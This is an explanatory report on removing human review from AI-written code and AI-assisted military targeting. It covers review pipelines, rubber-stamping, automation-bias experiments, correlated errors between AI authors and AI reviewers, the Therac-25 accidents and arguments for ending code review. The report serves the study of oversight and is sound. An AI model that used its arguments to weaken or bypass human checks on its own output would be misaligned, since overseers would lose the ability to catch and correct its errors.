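# Removing human review from AI-written code and AI-selected targets: the arguments and the evidence

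## What does human review do, and what counts as removing it?

In human review, a person examines an AI system's output and can reject or change it before it takes effect. Software companies review code before customers use it, and armed forces review targets before attacking them. AI systems now write some code and help find and rank targets, so quickly that reviewers struggle to keep up, and some engineers and officials want to reduce or end this review.

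Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, disclosed in a stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. The average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 figure, according to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. These figures don't measure how much of the code people review. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole batch of edits, or disclose how much of the code goes live without human changes. The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026, and its drafters expect a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report, NDTV's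 *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### From a request to live code

Suppose a customer reports that an online shop charges tax twice on some orders. Someone at the company asks for a fix, and a programmer takes the job or passes it to a coding agent, an AI system that can read, write and test code. A manager can stop the change at this point by deciding that the shop doesn't need it. The company can also leave this decision to an agent. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, two members of the team told Willison (2026) that Anthropic's staff can tell an agent to watch a chat channel and propose a fix for every bug report posted there.

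The author, human or AI, then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that stays separate from the main version of the code until it passes the team's checks. Automated tests usually come first. They run the new code on cases where the team already knows the right answer, such as an order with a known tax bill, and a wrong answer can block the change before any person looks at it. GitHub, a website where many teams keep their code, lets them make such tests compulsory. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a test with the status "skipped" or "neutral" also satisfies the rule, so a change can meet the requirement without passing every compulsory test.

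Next a reviewer reads the changed lines and approves them, asks for revisions or rejects them. GitHub's *Managing protected branches* explains that a team can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges the change. The team can also require approval from the code owner, the person responsible for that part of the program. And it can have an approval lapse if the author later edits the change, which prevents a programmer from getting approval for one version and merging another. These last two rules are optional, so the amount of human review depends on which settings a project's owners have turned on.

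Merging makes the change part of the main version. Deployment, which puts it into live use, can follow at once or in stages. InfoQ (2026) reported that the software company Rootly merges significant new features switched off. Its engineers then turn a feature on for their own team, next for a handful of customers, then for 10 percent and finally for everyone, and they can halt the rollout if something breaks. Rootly regards this as the real review. Unlike reading the code, however, watching a rollout reveals only the faults that show up in use, and the first customers have met those faults before anyone reacts. A double tax charge would probably surface within days, but a hole that lets an intruder read the customer database might stay open for months.

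Reading code before merging it has been the main quality check since Fagan formalised code inspection in 1976, according to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026). In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani notes that besides finding bugs, review teaches a team how its system fits together and tests the author's reasoning. A human author can explain that reasoning, but a coding agent usually discards it once the code exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct what the change was for. Osmani argues that review worked in the past because senior engineers happened to be able to read code faster than juniors could write it, whereas coding agents write code faster than senior engineers can read it.

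### From a detection to a strike

Targeting involves more stages and more kinds of expertise. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* treats it as a function of command, in which intelligence analysts, planners, operators and military lawyers all take part. Take a truck that a drone's camera picks up beside a warehouse. In the American procedure it would go through roughly these steps:

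1. Sensors detect the truck, and analysts judge whether it could be a target. They can discard it, or enter it on a no-strike list if it turns out to have legal protection, as a hospital's vehicle would.
2. Analysts turn more sensors on the truck to establish what it is and exactly where it is. If they cannot identify it, they keep looking and do not pass it on.
3. Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own limits on when it may fire. Military lawyers advise them. The staff can reject the target or attach restrictions to it, for example by ruling out certain munitions.
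4. Trained staff estimate the harm to civilians and their property from each weapon that could destroy the truck. The estimate does not settle the decision by itself, but a high enough one sends it up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.
5. A commander approves the strike, refuses it or changes it.
6. The order goes to a crew or unit, which confirms the identification again and watches for changes. If a bus pulls up beside the truck, the crew can still call off the attack.
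7. Analysts assess the damage. They can recommend a second strike, and they can correct the information behind the next one.

The last chance to stop a strike on an AI-selected target comes just before the weapon lands. A software team can try a change on a few users first and withdraw it if it is faulty, but a commander can't test a bombing this way or reverse it. This difference is smaller for code that runs a ventilator or a power grid, where a fault may kill someone before an engineer can withdraw the change.

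Even before AI, some targets went through these steps less thoroughly than others. The U.S. Air Force separates deliberate targeting, where staff have time to put a target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, where the target turns up too late for that. If the aircraft that spots a target also carries a suitable weapon, detection and identification can happen almost together, and approval becomes much shorter. Vetting every target would strain the capacity of American intelligence agencies, so they give additional vetting only to some, chiefly those that analysts could easily mistake for something else or that have both civilian and military uses. NDTV reported that the Pentagon has not released the April 2026 revision of its joint doctrine and that the only public edition dates from 2018, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much the procedure has changed since.

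### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and engineers often describe a person as being in, on or out of the "loop", meaning a cycle of decisions. The US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes definitions that the campaign group Human Rights Watch published in 2012. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets but uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and uses force while supervised by an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input.

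The same terms apply to software. A team that requires a person to approve every pull request keeps a human in the loop. If an agent merges changes by itself while engineers sample and audit the results, the engineers are on the loop. Osmani expects much of the profession to end up working this way. If nobody looks at the code or can stop the agents once they are running, humans are out of the loop.

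DiNapoli thinks the military should give up these labels, partly because they depend on what one counts as the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from obstacles. A driver doing the same things is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including the decision to switch the system on, but merely on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. A planned Air Force drone raises the same problem. A pilot in a crewed jet will direct a formation of uncrewed aircraft, and that pilot could count as in the loop or on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has classed a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

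DiNapoli's other main complaint, which matters more for the study of review, is that the labels set no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement. Officers count as "in the loop" whether they study a target for an hour or press "approve" after a glance. He would instead judge military AI by meaningful human control, a proposed standard that requires people to have real, informed influence over each use of force.

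### Recommending a target and attacking one

AI can help with targeting without controlling a weapon. Decision support systems like the Pentagon's Maven gather data and recommend options, such as a ranked list of targets, while a person makes the formal decision. An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Turkish outlet Anews explains that the operator may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely operated drone is not autonomous in this sense if its operator chooses the target and decides to fire. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

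Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. According to NDTV, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. By that account, American systems count as decision support rather than autonomous weapons.

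Human review can disappear with both autonomous weapons and decision support systems. Nobody approves the individual attack when the weapon is autonomous, while a person using a decision support system does, and the value of that approval depends on whether they have the time, information and authority to say no. If they don't, the review is nominal, also called rubber-stamping. An argument about AI and targeting that covered only autonomous weapons would leave out nominal review.

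### Three ways to lose the check

An organisation can remove human review by changing its rules to no longer require it, by giving the job to an AI reviewer, or by letting the workload grow until people approve code or targets without properly checking them.

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, explicitly bans human review. Its rule, published in February in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), is "Code must not be reviewed by humans". A second rule bars humans from writing the code. Agents write and test code until it meets specifications and scenarios that set out what the software should do. Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, placed the team at what another writer calls the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, where no human looks at the code. People can still shape the product through the specifications, but they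 have given up the chance to read a particular piece of code and reject it.

Anthropic's Claude Code team has replaced human reviewers with an AI reviewer for at least part of its product. At first, people reviewed every change. The team then looked for files in which the AI reviewer was catching all the problems, and stopped requiring a human to read changes to those files. When a change causes an incident, engineers add it to a set of test cases that later versions of the AI reviewer have to catch. As of July 2026, code owners still read every critical change to the core of the product, while the AI reviewer alone handled many changes to what the team calls the outer layers. Cat Wu, a member of the team, told Willison that reaching this stage took more than six months and that the general aim is for humans not to need to be in the loop.

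The web-hosting company Vercel has done something similar with a code base that receives over 400 pull requests a week. All of them used to need human approval. An agent now reviews and merges 58 percent without a human reviewer, according to Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. The code is still checked, but the quality of the check depends partly on whether author and checker tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Osmani considers these correlated errors a particular danger when the models come from the same family.

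Review can also weaken without anyone deciding to end it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year by March 2026 and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers told the company that they had the same problem and that many of their pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 percent to 54 percent after the company added an AI reviewer, which at that date could comment on a change but not approve it. Some changes need no comment, so the 16 percent figure is not a direct measure of nominal review, and Anthropic published it while launching a product meant to solve the problem. Still, the figure suggests that reviewers can read changes less closely while a rule requiring human approval stays in force and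 the project's history records an approval as before.

Sometimes code is merged without even a formal approval. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, tracked 22,000 developers and found that the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3 percent as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani, who cites the figure but warns that Faros has a commercial interest in it, stresses that nobody chose this outcome; reviewers fell behind and code was merged unread. Managers can add to the pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that had committed in mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer.

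The equivalent worry in targeting is that operators will still make the final call but will increasingly validate the model's logic instead of challenging it independently. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau describes this risk in *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*. It would be a case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence says it is wrong. Fecteau is giving his opinion as a serving officer who works with AI, not reporting a finding about particular strikes. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that machines may produce targets faster than people can confirm them.

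## When does a human check catch a machine's errors?

Reviewers sometimes let faulty outputs through and sometimes block sound ones. Weighing these mistakes against each other with simple arithmetic shows why the same review can be worth having for one AI system and not for another.

Suppose a system produces N outputs, and a share p of them is wrong. The reviewer misses a share m of the wrong ones and rejects a share f of the right ones. The review then stops N·p·(1−m) errors and blocks N·(1−p)·f good outputs. It is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the loss of those good outputs and of the reviewer's time combined.

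In an invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, misses 70 percent of the errors (m = 0.7) and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the good outputs (f = 0.02).

| | 10 percent of outputs wrong | 2 percent of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 20 |
| Errors stopped | 30 | 6 |
| Errors that get through | 70 | 14 |
| Good outputs blocked | 18 | about 20 |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but with the more accurate system they stop a fifth as many errors and block slightly more good work, because there is more good work to block. The more accurate system lets through fewer errors without review (20) than the less accurate system does with review (70).

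An error and a wrongful rejection usually do different amounts of harm. If they did equal harm and checking were free, the review would be worthwhile at a 10 percent error rate and harmful at 2 percent. Suppose instead that a wrongful rejection costs a software team $100 in rework, the average bug costs $1,000, and each review takes $10 of an engineer's time. Reviewing 1,000 changes then costs nearly $12,000 at either error rate, including the rework. The review prevents $30,000 in damage when 10 percent of changes are wrong but only $6,000 when 2 percent are, so the team should drop it once the error rate falls to 2 percent. If the code protects a customer database and the average bug costs $50,000, the review prevents $300,000 in damage even at the lower rate.

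Nobody can put a monetary value on a strike like this, but commanders must similarly weigh the chance that an error kills a family against the chance that a wrongful rejection leaves a rocket launcher free to fire. At the lower error rate, the review blocks a little over three lawful targets for each mistake it stops, and a commander who gives enough weight to the family will accept that. In air defence, the wrongful rejections can outweigh the mistakes prevented, because a crew that refuses to fire at a real missile may die.

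Sometimes human intervention increases the danger. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 jets launching from aircraft carriers. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot is still responsible and has to watch the launch closely.

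The model doesn't account for which errors the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 30 spelling mistakes and misses 70 security holes has the same m as one who misses all the spelling mistakes but catches 30 of the holes. The harm from a wrongful rejection also varies. A programmer can explain a blocked change and resubmit it the next morning, but a truck wrongly rejected as a target may have driven away by then.

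### The time for each item

How many errors a reviewer misses depends partly on how long they have. If a system produces 1,000 items a day, one reviewer on an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. Allowing about 29 minutes for each would take twenty reviewers on duty day and night, which requires at least sixty people, before allowing for weekends and holidays. Vercel, the web-hosting company, has over 400 pull requests a week, so a single engineer reading all of them in a 40-hour week would have about six minutes for each.

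Those twenty round-the-clock posts use 480 hours of work a day. If 2 percent of the items are wrong and the reviewers miss 70 percent of the errors, they spend 80 hours for every error they stop. With 29 minutes per item, they should miss fewer. If m, the share of errors missed, fell to 0.2, they would stop 16 errors a day at 30 hours each. The lone reviewer would spend four hours per error stopped, but only if m is still 0.7 at 86 seconds per item. That may be enough time to see that a picture shows a truck, but not to find out who has been using it or to follow a long code change through the rest of the program.

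### Why reviewers miss rare errors

In practice m, which has been held constant so far, tends to rise as the error rate falls. Psychologists have found that people searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50 percent to 1 percent raised the share of targets people missed from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Per 1,000 images, that means finding 465 of 500 targets at 50 percent prevalence and 7 of 10 at 1 percent.

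Training doesn't seem to protect people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the same cancers in their daily work than in the session. Radiologists' miss rates can reach 30 percent, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

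The radiologists could still see tumours as well as before. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual account. When targets are rare, people's ability to tell them from other things (sensitivity) hardly changes, but they demand more evidence before saying they have found one (a stricter criterion). According to a leading theory, they may also stop searching sooner.

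A stricter criterion for blocking outputs usually means fewer false alarms but more missed errors, so f tends to fall as m rises. If m rises to 0.85 and f falls to 0.01 at the 2 percent error rate, the review stops 3 errors per 1,000 outputs and blocks about 10 good outputs. Programmers would probably find this reviewer easier to work with, but the review would protect customers from only half as many errors.

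The strength of the effect is harder to judge in code review or targeting. In several of the experiments Caruso and colleagues describe, it appeared only when participants heard after each answer whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without such feedback, people instead began to count more things as targets. A code reviewer learns about only some missed bugs, months later, and an officer who approves a strike may never learn who died. Most of this research also involves searching pictures, which is closer to studying drone footage than to reading code.

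The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into the long stretches where targets were rare, but this also increased false alarms. Slowing people down has worked in other experiments, probably because some misses come from pressing the "nothing there" key out of habit.

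### Deferring to the machine and overruling it

People who review AI output also see the machine's answer, and they can give it too much weight or too little. Giving it too much weight is automation bias, which raises m. The opposite mistake is to discard the machine's advice despite evidence in its favour, which raises f. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) calls this algorithm aversion.

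Deferring to a machine and overriding it have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in Patriot missile batteries' automated tracking and identification systems helped cause two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

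Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft whose features the researchers had partly or wholly obscured. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their own answer.

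Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the probability of switching was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with roughly average amounts, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as evidence that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. People who had done well in the practice rounds were generally less likely to switch.

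The curve shows who relies on AI more, but not necessarily who relies on it too much, since switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The study also used members of the public as participants. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because fairly junior personnel would do this sort of identification. But even junior personnel have had training, and the study can't show what difference that makes.

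Kahn and colleagues looked for that difference by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025, and comparing them with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their analysis of mistakes used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Counting only the rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 percent.

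The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that it was still being tested. The adviser's testing status made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers.

Cadets and the public showed nearly the same level of algorithm aversion. The researchers counted cadets as rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate aversion, because the researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as not following the advice. The number of rounds in the analysis is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice. If it did, people who had already agreed with a correct AI were counted as rejecting its advice.

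The low rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging for armies, but it doesn't prove that military training reduces the bias. The public took the survey earlier, in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 percent, and adjusting for practice scores may not remove all of that advantage. They were students taking a 12-minute survey, so the result may not hold for officers many hours into a shift. The experiment could measure only errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and not errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Errors of omission matter at least as much for an engineer whose AI reviewer has found no problems in a change.

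*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. The study simulated drone warfare with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

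When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online, even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 percent for initial answers to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent.

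These participants could not look at the symbol again, so they had to weigh an uncertain memory against the robot's advice, and nobody told them how often either had been right. Deferring was reasonable if they believed the robot saw better than they did, and online participants on average rated it more capable than themselves. The people in the West Point comparison could look again at the wings and tail. The samples and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap in results suggests that reviewers resist bad advice better when they have evidence that doesn't come from the machine.

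Holbrook and colleagues note that their task does not resemble real military procedure, and they recommend testing soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. Their results show how readily untrained people defer when unsure, but not how a trained analyst with an hour of video would behave. People also don't defer on every subject. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants who received ethical advice from a robot in a military scenario often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following the advice blindly.

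In both the aircraft and the drone experiments, participants had to make their own judgment before they got the machine's advice. Reviewers at work usually see the AI's answer first and may never form their own, so the experiments could understate how much reviewers defer. The advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time, which no company or army would tolerate. Better systems may be harder to check, since a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

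### When the reviewer is worse than the machine

Human review makes the final result less accurate than the machine alone if the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, so nearly all were a form of human review.

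The differences here are in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

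In one of the experiments, an AI judging whether hotel reviews were fake was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and people with the AI 69 percent. The people working with the AI must therefore have spoiled more of its answers than they fixed. The same experiment tested bird identification, where the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Here they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes the AI made in every 100 answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. If so, reviewers will add less as AI systems overtake them at more tasks.

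In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The results, from 420 papers, were similar: people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the division of labour may not have been the cause.

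These averages don't justify removing reviewers. The experiments mostly score overall performance, but the harm from an error depends on the task. A reviewer who misjudges four hotel reviews is a nuisance, while one who delays four lawful strikes but stops an attack on a school has done well. Results also varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or people paid to do small online jobs. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference by type of participant. In the 2026 analysis, the online workers gained less from AI than others did, but how much AI helps people is weak evidence of how well specialists catch its errors. The useful comparison for a team is between its own reviewers and its own AI on the mistakes that would do serious harm.

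### When a second checker misses the same errors

An obvious response to a high miss rate, m, is to add another checker. Suppose an AI reviewer and a human reviewer each miss 30 of every 100 errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer will catch 70 percent of the errors the first let through, leaving 9. All 30 will remain if both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. When both have the same miss rate m, the share of errors that gets past both is m² + r·m·(1−m), where r is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, about 20 errors in 100 get through, more than twice the 9 that get through when the misses are unrelated.

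Even a single checker catches fewer errors when its mistakes are correlated with the author's. Suppose a coding agent misreads a request and writes code and tests that correctly implement its misreading. A reviewer built on the same model may misread the request in the same way. If the reviewer's makers measured its miss rate on bugs that people had planted, that rate will understate how often it misses the agent's own mistakes, which the model is prone to overlook.

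Using a model from another company to check the work should help, but it is hard to know by how much. Vaccaro and colleagues had an agent from a different model family audit the AI agents that did their 2026 analysis. The auditor and the agents largely agreed, but the researchers warn that models from different families may make similar errors, so agreement does not establish that either is right. They do not measure how often this happens.

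Human checkers can share blind spots too. Two analysts watching the same blurred video may both mistake a shovel for a rifle, and a second approver may look less carefully after seeing that a respected colleague has already signed. Automation bias also leads people to repeat the machine's errors. A reviewer who always defers to the AI when they disagree will miss every error it makes, however good their own judgement is. A second person can still be worth having. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases to keep breast screeners alert did not raise detection above what double screening achieved.

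### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, had no AI, but its accidents show that a person's confirmation can do little to catch a machine's errors. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six known accidents, three of them fatal, in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

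When the software detected a less serious problem, it paused the treatment, and the operator could press "P" for "proceed" up to five times before having to reset the machine fully. *The Operator Interface*, a companion to Leveson and Turner's account, describes error messages that were often just the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual didn't explain. At one clinic, problems with the dose rate caused an average of 40 such interruptions on some days. Most malfunctions posed no danger to the patient. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to them. She also said her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

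On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to treat a man's back. She typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that it should have been "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The screen showed the settings as verified. She turned on the beam, and the machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units of radiation instead of the 202 she had requested. It looked like an ordinary underdose, so she pressed "P" to continue. She could not see or hear the patient in the shielded room because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. He died five months later. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000.

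The operator had caught her own typing mistake because she knew what treatment the patient should have, but she didn't know what state the machine was in. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if someone corrected an entry fast enough, one part of the software could act on the old entry while another acted on the new one. The software didn't check whether the two matched. The false reading then gave her a reason to continue, and she had no working view of the patient to contradict it. For this fault, m was close to 1, and a more conscientious operator would probably have done the same.

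The manufacturer's engineers also missed the fault. They tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the malfunction, and one reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator corrected the same kind of entry, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then had the operator repeat what she had done, and he practised the correction until he could type it fast enough to trigger the fault. His investigation found the error, but only after two patients had received fatal doses, and he had far more time and information than the operator had at the console.

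Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the U.S. Digital Service, applied the case to military AI in an opinion piece for Military Times. He argued that a person who is there only to sign off on a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure", because attention wanes and skills fade, and that the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight. The Therac-25 case supports his claim about attention. Whether an empty check is worse than no check depends on what people do because they trust it. After a patient was injured at another hospital, in Yakima, staff ruled out a machine fault, partly because the manufacturer had told them that new safety devices had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

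An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug. The one used for training at the University of Chicago blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students arrived. Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The bug didn't endanger patients, because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that stopped the beam from turning on regardless of what the software did or which key the operator pressed.

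## Why do some engineers want to stop reading AI-written code?

Some engineers want to stop reading AI-written code because, they argue, there is now too much of it for anyone to keep up with, and reviewers often approved changes without reading them closely anyway. They think people do more good by specifying what the software should do and testing whether it does. They hope automatic checks will block faulty changes even when no person notices the fault.

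### More code than people can read

The first headline finding of a retreat that the consultancy Thoughtworks ran in 2026 was that verification has replaced writing as the bottleneck in producing code, according to Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*. Holkeri (2026), in *Should humans still review all your code?*, reports that the median number of changed lines per pull request rose by 97.5 percent in a year among the larger customers of Swarmia, which sells engineering metrics. A reviewer who gets as many pull requests as before therefore has about twice as much to read.

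Reviewers were struggling before coding agents arrived. Ankit Jain, who runs Aviator, a company that sells tools for shipping AI-written code, writes in *How to Kill the Code Review* (2026) that he found pull requests waiting for days and busy reviewers skimming 500-line changes in every engineering organisation he has talked to. He adds that teams shipped software for decades without line-by-line review, which one veteran engineer says became universal only around 2012 to 2014. Companies can therefore survive without it, but in those earlier teams the author had at least thought through the code while typing it, whereas no person may have thought through code written by an agent.

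The programmer Mark Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then reflected that reading code had never guaranteed this either. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) compares the question to the one about self-driving cars, which only have to drive better than people do. He sees no inherent barrier to AI-driven development doing better than people, but he doesn't claim that it already does.

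David Poll, whom Fowler quotes, thinks this debate overstates the role of bugs and that a reviewer's main job is to decide whether a change belongs in the product. Jain replies in Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong* that a team should decide this while planning, because a 500-line change only records a decision somebody has already made. That works for the decision to build a feature, but an agent makes many smaller decisions as it writes, and if the plan doesn't mention them, no person has made them before the code exists.

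The volume of AI-written code has not made everyone stop reviewing it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked public GitHub projects and found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 towards 14 percent by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. For 40.1 percent of the agents' pull requests, however, the only human reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if those reviews count as independent, and less if they don't.

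### Monperrus's three claims

The fullest academic case for removing human review is the paper by Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He argues first that agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people. He cites a Microsoft study which concluded that reviews rarely catch deep logical bugs, and notes that an agent can compare a change with the full file, all the tests and the project's history. Formatting tools already enforce much of a team's style. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team. To replace this, he proposes that agents write an explanation whenever a change is merged. This is his weakest substitute, because a conscientious reviewer has to understand a change before approving it, while nobody has to read an explanation. Monperrus accepts that teams could lose informal conversation and suggests pair programming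 and mentoring to replace it.

Monperrus's second claim is that having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end. Agents produce plausible code whose faults may appear only when someone runs the full tests or traces data through the program. The reviewer sees that the code looks right and the tests pass, and approves it. The review queue also grows as agents get faster. The study Monperrus cites for this rubber-stamping dates from 2015, so it can't show how people review code written by agents.

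Third, Monperrus argues that review no longer justifies the time it takes for most routine changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their time on it, and authors often wait more than a day for comments. He argues that this time and delay stay the same while agents improve and leave fewer errors that only a human would catch. The argument depends on how many of those errors remain, which he doesn't estimate. He lists a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers as future research and acknowledges that without one, claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence. Some of his evidence on AI reviewers comes from studies from 2022 and 2023, which probably understate what current agents can do.

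His proposal is narrower than his title suggests. An independent agent would review each change, and a person would see a summary and step in when the agents were unsure or the change was risky enough. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and code that regulations require a named person to answer for. In the earlier example with invented costs, he would end human review for the $1,000 bugs but keep it for the $50,000 ones.

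### Robert C. Martin's constraints

Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, which persuaded many programmers to write code that people could read like prose. On 23 July 2026 he wrote in a post that he reads none of the code his agents write, because doing so would lose the productivity he gains from them. In the post, which Seemann quotes, he says he puts the agents under "extreme constraints", including many kinds of tests and quality measures, and has very high confidence in code that passes them all.

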